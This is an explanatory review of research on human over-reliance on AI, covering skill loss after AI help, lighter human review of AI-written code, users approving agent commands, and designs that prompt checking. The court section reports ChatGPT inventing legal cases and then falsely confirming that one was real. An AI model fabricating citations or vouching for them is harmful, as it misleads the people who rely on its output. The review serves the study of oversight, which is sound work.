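| Task | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
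| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All of these differences were significant except for skipping in the second experiment.

The first experiment exaggerates the effect because its exclusion rule left more weak participants in the AI group. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could pass by copying its answers, so 25% of the people without AI were excluded and only 3% of those with it. In the second experiment, the researchers screened everyone with a test taken before the AI appeared. They also gave people in the comparison group a sidebar with solutions they had already seen, then removed it, so that both groups lost something from the screen. The gap in problems solved shrank from 16 percentage points in the first experiment to 6 in the second.

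Results seemed to depend on how people used the AI. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had it said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Another 27% had asked for hints or clarification, and they solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the comparison group. The remaining 12% said they had not used the AI, and they solved 89%.

The people who ignored the AI system did better at fractions than the comparison group, who solved 77%, but a system they ignored can hardly have caused this. They were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, although the four groups had not differed significantly on the first test. Likewise, those who asked for answers were probably less able or less motivated, which would account for some of their poor results. The fairest estimate of the effect is therefore the 6-point gap between everyone who was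 offered the AI and everyone who was not.

Liu and colleagues suggest that fast answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels like more effort. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. Another, simpler explanation is that the comparison group had just practised on 11 or 12 fraction problems, while someone who typed "answer?" each time had practised on none. Missing practice disadvantages learners, but it is different from losing a skill they already had.

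Frustration may also have contributed, because people lost a helper that had been doing most of their work. To test whether the effect is specific to AI, researchers could give another group a human tutor or a book of answers and then take that away. The experiments also ended within minutes of the AI's removal, so they did not test whether the losses wear off or build up over months or years. The paper warns of profound effects if they build up.

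### A month of judging headlines

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested judgement more directly than fraction problems do, by asking people whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. In each of three sessions over four weeks, participants judged four items alone, discussed the same four with a chatbot and judged them again. They then judged new items without help. The researchers recruited 105 people and analysed data from the 67 who completed every session and passed the attention checks.

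In one study, a chatbot built on GPT-4o tried to persuade participants of the correct answer. Their accuracy on the items they discussed with it rose by an average of 21 percentage points. The researchers had already removed every item that the chatbot misclassified, so participants were learning to trust an adviser that was almost always right.

Participants' accuracy on new items straight after the conversations was 15.3 percentage points lower in week four than in the first session. Each person judged about four such items per session, so this is about 0.6 fewer right answers per person. Nearly all of the fall was on fake items. Participants recognised real news about as well as before, so they had not merely become generally more suspicious or more trusting.

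Rani and colleagues suggest that people who learned to rely on the chatbot for checking became less vigilant. But, as they acknowledge, the study had no control group that judged headlines for a month without AI. Such a group might have become bored by the third session too. The study used only 49 items, so the fakes in later sessions may also have been harder to spot. Both scores in the comparison came after a conversation with the chatbot, so the 15.3 points measure a change over the month, not the difference between people who have used AI and people who haven't.

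Each session also began with an unaided test, which measured how people did after about two weeks without the chatbot. Accuracy on this test was 6.8 points lower in week four than at the start, but the difference was not significant. The researchers take the smaller fall as a sign that people partly recovered between sessions, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7, so the data are compatible with no recovery. There was no sign that a month of correct explanations taught people to spot fakes.

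The researchers classed 18 of the 67 participants as initially sceptical but later convinced that the AI was teaching them. The paper does not report separate accuracy for these 18, but the full group did not improve. Respondents to surveys that ask whether AI has changed their thinking could similarly misjudge its effect on them.

### The unreported test of judging ideas

None of these experiments tested whether producing ideas with AI makes people worse at choosing among ideas later. Heshmati and Li (2025) registered a trial to test this, *The Effect of AI on Idea Generation and Evaluation*. They planned to randomly assign 200 people to generate business ideas either with ChatGPT or alone. Everyone would then generate more ideas and evaluate some without AI. The researchers would measure how closely these evaluations matched the ideas' actual performance.

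This design would avoid several weaknesses of the other studies because it has a randomised comparison group, measures judgement directly, and compares that judgement with real results instead of another person's opinion. With 100 people in each group, the trial could usually detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations but might miss a smaller one. Because the unaided task follows the first task, the trial would measure short-term effects, not the effects of years of use.

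The registry marks the trial, a direct test of the question, as completed but lists no results as of its last update in July 2026.

### How long the effects last

The studies differ most in when they measured people and whom they compared:

| Evidence | Comparison | Result without AI | Time since using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three surveys | People who use or trust AI more and less | No separate test of work after AI use | Not applicable |
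| Polish colonoscopies | The same doctors before and after AI arrived | Detection fell by 6 points | AI use continued on other days |
| Norwegian colonoscopies | The same doctors before AI and after its removal | No significant change | Months, on average |
| Fractions and reading | Randomised group without AI | 6 to 16 points fewer problems solved | Minutes |
| Headlines, after the chatbot | The same people in weeks zero and four | Accuracy fell by 15.3 points | Minutes |
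| Headlines, before the chatbot | The same people in weeks zero and four | No significant change | About two weeks |

Most of the evidence indicates that people do worse without AI shortly after using it, or while they still use it regularly. Only the experiments with fractions and reading establish that AI caused this, and they tested problem-solving, not the evaluation of a machine's output. The surveys are consistent with a loss of judgement but are weak evidence for one.

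The studies disagree on whether the loss lasts. The Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss after months without the software, and the headline study is too small to settle the question. Reliance may harm students more than experienced doctors, because students have yet to acquire the skill. Choudhuri and colleagues cite an experiment by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had studied with unrestricted access to ChatGPT did substantially worse on tests several weeks later. This effect lasted longer than any in the table, but it concerns knowledge the students never gained rather than a loss of judgement.

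If the short-term effect carries over to appeal letters, the fundraiser could reduce it by choosing the final letter the next morning instead of at the end of a long session with the chatbot. None of these studies tested this, and one night may not be long enough, but waiting is easy when the deadline is a few days away.

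## What records from workplaces and courts show

Workplace records show real decisions, but seldom whether the outputs people accepted were right. Software development leaves some of the best records. A programmer or an AI agent proposes a change to a program (a "pull request"), and colleagues can comment on it, ask for revisions or approve it before it becomes part of the program. Each step leaves a dated entry, as does any later reversal. According to GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere*, more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, the main site for such work, involve an AI agent.

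### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company set its engineers a one-year target of using AI to double the number of changes they merged each month. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

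By the end, each active developer was producing about twice as many changes as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-written. The total number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. The company relied increasingly on automated reviewers:

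| Share of changes with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The total amount of human review rose even as the share of changes reviewed fell. For every 100 changes in early 2025, the company later produced about 310. At the rates in the table, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment as before.

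An approval without comments may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong. But reviewers had twice as many changes to handle, so reading each one as closely as before would have doubled their reviewing time. Changes that did get written comments moved no faster, and the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first draft to merging in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before the surge. The company kept up by sending a smaller share of its changes through this kind of review.

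### Two readings of the flat defect rate

Quality did not visibly fall, and the share of changes that reversed an earlier one declined slightly. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the week after an AI-written change than after their other changes, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. They were busier in general after AI-written changes, and the difference between the two increases was not significant.

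Perhaps the comments that human reviewers stopped making had pointed out few serious faults, or the automated reviewers caught the same ones. If so, the human reviewers were right to save their effort.

Alternatively, more faults may have got through without showing up in these measures. He and colleagues acknowledge that reversals and quick fixes do not capture outages or code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. The share of reversals can also fall because the total number of changes is rising quickly. And a project reverses a faulty change only after somebody notices the fault, so less scrutiny could reduce the number of reversals.

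The comparison of follow-up fixes also cannot show whether lighter review let more faults through. It compares AI-written changes with other changes that the same developer made in the same month, and people were about equally likely to review both kinds. If more faults got through in both, the comparison would show no difference.

One result gives some support to the second reading. The researchers estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, AI raised bug fixes per developer to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for changes of all kinds. The extra fixes may have repaired new faults in AI-written code, but they may also have cleared a backlog of old ones. AI tools also write clearer titles, which makes fixes easier to identify and count.

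The evidence makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but it does not rule out a gradual decline. The company could test for one by randomly assigning some changes to thorough human review, then comparing how many serious faults reach customers from those changes and from the rest. Other firms may see different results, because this company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects, where AI helped most.

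### Review in open-source projects

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined 2,135 public projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. In the later period, someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of merged changes that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically lower, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points.

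The gap appears when every change counts equally, which gives the most weight to projects that merge the most changes. It disappeared when the researchers instead weighted projects by their number of regular contributors. In April 2026, for example, people reviewed 70.4% of AI-assisted changes and 78.5% of the others when every change counted equally, but 78.0% and 77.5% when projects were weighted by contributors. Lower review rates may therefore be concentrated in projects where a few people merge a large number of AI-assisted changes.

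The lowest review rates were for 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and under 30% at the lowest point in 2026. In projects that were active throughout, the later rate was about 40%. The researchers identified the accounts by volume alone, so some of their changes may come from older kinds of automation. The accounts' share of merged changes rose from 4.7% to 15.2%, so their low review rate matters more than it did.

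Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, the rate was 36% of its early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for the rest. Bodkin and colleagues take this as a sign of declining attention, but if AI tools use more lines to do the same job, the rate will fall even when reviewers are just as careful. The changes not labeled AI-assisted also include some AI-written code, because the researchers could detect AI only when a tool left a trace.

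Comparing different projects can mislead even more. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 changes that AI agents proposed to popular projects. But in projects that received changes from both agents and humans, 29% of the agents' changes had no recorded review, compared with 35% of the human-written ones. People took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' changes and 30.8% of the human-written ones. These figures all understate how often somebody looked at a change, because the researchers counted changes without comments as unreviewed.

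The greater difference was in what people wrote. About 26% of human comments on the agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, for instance to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. Someone may give such an instruction after reading the code closely or after only glancing at an error message. Duma and colleagues also counted remarks such as "thanks" as human review, so the other comments do not necessarily show that someone evaluated the code either.

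### Whether reviewers become more lenient

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed AI agents' changes at least ten times over seven months in 2025. The reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects did not rise over these months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

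Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which reviewers inspected the agents' code less closely after repeated good experiences. But developers also updated the agents during 2025, so approvals may have risen because the code improved. The researchers argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting as closely, whereas those whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. However, comments often point out problems, and better code has fewer problems, so improved code would produce the same pattern. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also finds rising approval, but it uses the same dataset, so it is not independent confirmation.

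In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found an apparently opposite trend in another collection of projects. The share of merged agent-written changes that had no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near 14% in early 2026, about the same as for human-written changes. Both trends could be real, because a project can review more of its changes while reviewing each one less closely.

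The second result also depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of the agents' changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it. The agents' changes received independent review more often than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less often if the developer counts as the author. The developer knows what the agent was supposed to do, but may not notice a mistake in their own request.

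Other evidence suggests that people treat AI-written code with some caution. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. The extra rounds could mean closer scrutiny or worse code. Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they initially trusted AI-written changes less, but the survey did not include direct observation of their reviews.

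### What users let an AI agent do

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command or alters a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans.

Nearly all of the requests may have been safe, so the 97% alone does not show over-reliance. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each person's session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, an automated check that the company was about to make the default, blocked 89% of the same commands.

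Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop is consistent with complacency, but people who click quickly also reach their fiftieth request sooner, so unless Anthropic chose when to make the swap at random, the later group may have been less careful from the start. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and might have been more careful if they had been. Anthropic used the results to argue for auto mode, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly.

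Many users had already given up some of this control. By Anthropic's count, 62% of them had at some point turned off the requests or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests off.

As users gain experience, they approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more. jc-aiwiki summarises an Anthropic study from February 2026 in which people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without individual approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for people with 750 or more sessions. The rate of interruptions rose from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users interrupt more during complex tasks, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

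Users seem to shift from checking every step to watching for trouble, which may be a better use of attention. But the number of interruptions does not measure how many problems they missed. The comparison may also overstate how much individuals change, because people who had bad experiences with the agent are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 ordinary conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. When Claude produced something such as a document or a program, users gave more detailed instructions than in other conversations, but they were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

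Users may have tested the program or shown the document to a colleague, which the chat log would not record. Anthropic also included only conversations with several exchanges, which excluded people who stopped after the first answer. Those people may be the most likely to have accepted an answer without checking it.

Company logs also rarely show whether the output was right. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Novices had success backed by evidence, such as passed tests, in 15% of their sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate expertise in the task.

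However, a model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and it treated correcting Claude as a sign of expertise. Anthropic also could not see whether people later used the code.

### Invented citations in court and in a government report

Court records can show that an output was wrong and how the people responsible failed to catch it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in New York, the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for legal research and relied on court decisions that did not exist. In June 2023, the court fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000.

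Schwartz tried to check one of the cases by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT said it was. His colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing without reading the decisions it cited. Neither man checked the cases independently, although a search of a legal database would have exposed the problem.

In July 2025, Australia's employment department published a report on its welfare compliance system. The consultancy Deloitte had written the report for about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited nonexistent academic works. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. That October, the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model. Language models are known to invent references, though the disclosure does not prove that one did so here. Deloitte agreed to repay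 part of its fee. The department said that the report's recommendations had not changed.

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It had several hundred entries by the end of 2025.

A count of court filings found to contain AI errors shows that the failure recurs, but not how often it happens, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers have prepared with AI without trouble. A rising count could mean that more lawyers use AI, that they check it less, or that judges and opponents have learned to look for invented cases. The count also probably overrepresents errors that are easy to prove. Anyone with a legal database can confirm in minutes that a decision does not exist, but finding that a filing has misstated a real one takes much longer.

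## Trials of ways to make people check more carefully

Telling people to be careful achieved little in the early automation experiments. Later researchers changed the task so that people had to think before they could accept an output. Such a change is useful only if it makes people reject more wrong outputs without rejecting many more right ones.

### Delaying or hiding the answer

A cognitive forcing function interrupts a quick, habitual decision and makes the person think. The idea comes from medicine, where examples include checklists, a pause before settling on a diagnosis, and a requirement that the doctor explicitly rule out an alternative. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice. Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted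 similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and estimated how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste. For a quarter of the meals, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and so suggested removing the wrong ingredient.

In some blocks of questions, people saw the suggestion and explanation at once. In others, they worked under one of three forcing designs. They had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first and then decide whether to change it. The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove:

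| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Over-reliance fell from 64% to 48%, but people still did much worse on these meals than those who had no AI. On the full decision, which included choosing the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not a significant difference. None of the three designs did significantly better than the others.

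The forcing designs also left overall accuracy almost unchanged, although people caught more errors. The figures imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on the meals where the AI was right, which cancelled most of the gain. If both effects stayed the same at other error rates, forcing would improve accuracy only when more than about 21% of suggestions were wrong. This estimate is rough because the 5-point loss comes from small differences between averages and could be due to chance.

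Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Their evidence is mainly that people who trusted and liked the system more did worse when it was wrong. That could happen under any design, since people who trust a system are more likely to follow it. The average ratings differed little between designs. When asked if they would like to use the system often, people gave the forcing designs 3.62 out of 5 and the others 3.78, which was not a significant difference, though they found the forcing designs significantly more complex.

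The researchers also concluded that forcing mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. This was true of the full decision. When the AI was wrong, these people went from 2% to 11% correct, while the rest went from 3% to 6%. But both groups improved about equally at choosing which ingredient to remove (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%).

*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative designs in chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in psychiatric assessments of violence risk. Making people decide first can also make good advice less useful. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which suggestions improved doctors' diagnostic accuracy when they arrived before the doctors had formed a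 hypothesis, but helped very little afterwards. People who have already chosen an answer may resist good advice as well as bad.

### Giving a reason in writing

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested a different kind of forcing on students in a university data science course. The students each wrote a short study proposal, and GPT-4.1 then produced eight suggestions for improving it, four designed to be sound and four to be flawed. Of the flawed suggestions, one cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, one recommended an irrelevant data source, one drew an illogical conclusion from possible results, and one proposed a structure unsuited to a proposal.

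In the main comparison, 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion, and another 64 also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

| | Decision only | Decision with a written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

With the requirement, students accepted each of the four flawed suggestions less often, and the small rise in their acceptance of sound ones was not significant. The average student made about 5.8 good decisions out of eight with the requirement and 4.6 without it. Unlike the forcing designs in the meal experiment, the requirement helped students catch errors with no sign that they lost the benefit of good advice.

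The students' reasons were often shallow. Those who accepted flawed suggestions wrote comments like "worth adding" or repeated the AI's claims about the benefits. Some students rejected every flawed suggestion with the same phrase, "Not really necessary". Only 14 of those who rejected the invented theory mentioned that it was factually wrong. Another 18 rejected it only because it was irrelevant to their hypothesis or contradicted it, so they might well have accepted an invented theory that supported their argument.

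It is unclear why requiring students to write reasons worked, because those students also spent longer on the task, and being asked for a reason may have hinted that something was wrong. Tao and colleagues point out that a hint alone should have made students more suspicious of the sound suggestions too, which did not happen. To separate the effects, they propose giving another group an equally long writing task that does not involve evaluating the suggestions.

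Half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than a student would normally see, and the work was ungraded. The researchers also did not measure whether the revised proposals were better. A fundraiser who had to justify each change to an appeal letter might make fewer bad changes but could still miss an invented statistic that made the charity look good.

### Questioning the AI's plan

AI systems often show a plan before or alongside the finished work on longer tasks. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about the plan help people notice errors in it. They had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained an error (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps) that carried over into the draft.

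One group answered questions about assumptions. They picked a step in the plan and said what the AI must have assumed to include it, choosing from a list or writing their own answer. A second group answered "what if" questions. They picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both kinds and a fourth answered neither. Everyone then wrote feedback on the AI's work, and the researchers counted a failure to notice the error as over-reliance.

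The assumptions group had the lowest rate of over-reliance and the "what if" group the highest, a significant difference. But neither group differed significantly from the people who got no questions. The experiment therefore supports asking questions about assumptions over "what if" questions, but it is only weak evidence that asking about assumptions is better than asking no questions.

The paper's statistical model makes the result harder to interpret. The assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback in the raw data, but it appears the least accurate after adjustment for differences between people and tasks. The model also reverses the order of the tasks, so people seem to do better on the plans with errors. Both reversals would make sense if the model had predicted mistakes instead of correct answers. In that case, assumptions questions would have roughly halved the odds of a mistake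 compared with no questions. The paper does not say that the model did this, so the adjusted result is weak evidence for or against assumptions questions.

Ghosh and colleagues attribute the difference between the two kinds of question to the thinking skills each requires. However, GPT-4o had written a list of possible assumptions for each step, while the "what if" questions followed a fixed template. People in the assumptions group may have caught more errors because the list gave them information about the plan. For example, in a separate set of 12 interviews, one person noticed that the AI had assumed access to information not in the source document.

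Answering both kinds of question did not help people significantly more than answering either kind alone, though they rated the combination most helpful. People's opinions of a checking tool therefore do not reliably show whether it works.

### Evidence in place of a recommendation

Another approach is to withhold the AI's recommendation so that people cannot simply accept it. In "evaluative AI", a framework that the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed in 2023, the system gives evidence for and against each option and leaves the person to decide.

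Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, tested this on 375 people in Germany. Each participant saw 20 facts about each of four individuals, such as their age and education, and estimated the probability that the individual earned more than the median income. Accuracy affected participants' pay and was measured with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

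| Help from the AI | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, so the experiment does not show that evaluative AI made people less accurate. But people took significantly longer with it than with only a recommendation, with no sign of a benefit. Only 63% of the people who could request the evidence opened it in every round. The AI alone scored 0.178, not much better than unaided people, so there was little room for any design to help.

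An earlier experiment by Le and colleagues (2024), which Kornowicz describes, had a better result. Showing evidence without a recommendation improved decisions about house prices and took no extra time. Some of the evidence was on screen from the start, so people did not have to ask for it. Kornowicz also cites work by Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in which people who saw an explanation without a recommendation made better decisions and learned more.

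### Equal accuracy with different errors

Accuracy can hide a change in the kind of mistakes people make. Suppose two fundraisers each decide whether 100 gifts qualify for tax relief, and 50 of them do. One is cautious about saying yes and the other is lenient:

| | Cautious | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Said yes to the 50 gifts that qualify | 30 | 40 |
| Said yes to the 50 gifts that do not | 10 | 20 |
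| Right answers out of 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.29 | −0.29 |

The last two rows come from signal detection theory. Sensitivity measures how well a person can tell true cases from false ones. The criterion measures how much evidence the person needs before saying yes, and a lower value means that less will do. If H is the share of true cases that get a yes, F is the share of false cases that get a yes, and Z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, then:

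d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

The two fundraisers are equally accurate and equally good at telling the gifts apart, but the lenient one makes twice as many false claims. If a false claim costs the charity five times as much as a missed one, the lenient fundraiser's mistakes cost about 57% more.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) used these measures to compare recommendations with evidence. They showed 290 people in Britain sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some got no help, some got a recommendation from GPT-4, with or without additional information, and some could explore evidence without a recommendation. The researchers set GPT-4's accuracy at 70%.

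The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy or sensitivity, but they did differ in criterion. Compared with people who had no help, the criterion was 0.19 lower for people who saw a recommendation and 0.34 lower for those who also saw an explanation. It was 0.09 lower for people who saw only evidence, but this difference was not significant. People who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their knowledge had no effect on the criterion.

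Benk and Miller call this shift a "hidden bias". Whether it is harmful depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. People without help were very cautious, with a criterion of about 1.16, so recommendations brought the two kinds of error closer to balance. That would be a problem for a forensic analyst who must not accuse the wrong person, but could be an improvement for someone who misses too much. The difference between evidence only and a plain recommendation is also small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates, though the case against recommendations with explanations is stronger.

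The same measures can separate better judgement from general suspicion when people accept or reject AI suggestions. Accepting a sound suggestion counts as a correct yes, and accepting a flawed one counts as a false yes. The average acceptance rates in the classroom experiment imply that written reasons raised sensitivity from about 0.5 to 1.3 but raised the criterion only from −0.6 to −0.4, so the students mainly became better at telling good suggestions from bad. In the used-car experiment, explanations left sensitivity at about 0.3 and lowered the criterion from −0.3 to −0.4, which means they made people more willing to accept both sound and flawed advice.

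### Explanations that people can check

Differences in the effort of checking may explain much of the apparent conflict between results on explanations. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, with 731 people, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. If an answer about tax relief quotes the relevant rule, the fundraiser can compare the two in a minute. Checking a fluent paragraph about why the gift qualifies may take as long as finding the rule.

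Spitzer and colleagues compared several ways of presenting GPT-4's diagnoses in an experiment with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or more scans. Some worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

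| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (not significant) | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91% to 94% | 30% |

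The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was right. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did best, and the researchers conclude that the reasoning helped them identify errors. But these radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. They seem to have done better than that group because they received better advice and followed right advice more often.

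After the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, step-by-step reasoning was no longer significantly better than either of the other formats. It also had no significant effect when they looked only at cases where the AI was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. The formats can therefore change decisions partly by changing how often the AI is right.

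The result for the list of five is more worrying. The list contained the right diagnosis in 80% of cases, but its first item was right in only 65%, and radiologists often agreed with that item when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that people feel a list covers every possibility, so they stop looking for others. The comparison between formats is not exact, because each format was wrong on a different number of cases, and some wrong diagnoses may be more tempting than others.

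Leaving out part of an explanation to make people think seems to be less effective than giving all of it. In an experiment summarised in *AI Watchdog*, people relied on wrong answers less when they saw partial solutions than when they saw no explanation, and less still when they saw complete solutions. Links to sources may also help, provided the sources are genuine and people open them. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) cites a study in which explanations increased trust in both right and wrong answers, while clickable sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones.

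### Presenting a set of options

Commercial writing assistants often list a dozen changes and offer to make them all at once. Accepting everything takes one click, but accepting only some of the changes requires considering each one. Tao and colleagues expected that separate decisions would make students more selective, so they gave a third group of 62 students a choice between accepting all eight suggestions, rejecting all of them and accepting some. The proportion who accepted everything was nearly the same, at 32% in this group and 31% among the students who had to decide on each suggestion separately.

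That comparison is less reliable than the one about written reasons. A configuration error stopped students who chose "some" from selecting more than one suggestion, although it did not affect their first choice. The groups were also so small that the experiment could have missed a true difference of about 15 percentage points. Every student saw all eight suggestions together, so the experiment tested the effect of deciding on each suggestion separately, not of seeing them one at a time.

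Other changes to how people see a set are still proposals, or have had only slight tests:

| Change | Status | Result or reason to expect one |
|---|---|---|
| Separate decisions instead of an accept-all button | Tested | No visible difference in how many people accepted everything |
| A written reason for each decision | Tested | Fewer flawed suggestions accepted |
| One reasoned diagnosis instead of a list of five | Tested, but length of list and type of explanation changed together | Better diagnoses before adjustment |
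| Fewer, more distinct drafts | Proposed | People may judge a short list more accurately, and near-copies add little |
| Drafts shown one after another | Proposed | People may be less drawn to the middle of the set |
| A display of how much AI text a writer has reused | Tried with four people | Greater awareness of reuse |

The case for fewer, more distinct drafts is mostly theoretical, because few experiments on choice overload measured how good the chosen option was. A direct test would give some people fifty fundraising letters and others ten distinct letters from the same fifty, then compare how much money their picks raised. Shortening the list could also remove the best letter, as sometimes happens when a machine screens ideas.

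People choosing from grids of posters preferred central designs. Showing the options one at a time would make it harder to see the average of the set at a glance, which might weaken this preference. But people would then have to remember earlier options, and might favour the first or last one they saw. An experiment could separate these effects by showing the same posters to some people in a grid and to others one at a time, in different orders.

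### What developers ask of their assistants

AI companies can also try to reduce over-reliance by changing how the assistant behaves. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts and respect users' freedom. When OpenAI introduced an earlier version, it wrote that its models should help users "make their own best decisions", clarify assumptions and uncertain details, avoid steering users with an agenda, and give critical feedback when appropriate.

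Anthropic has a similar document for its assistant. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have, and write that the document plays a crucial role in training.

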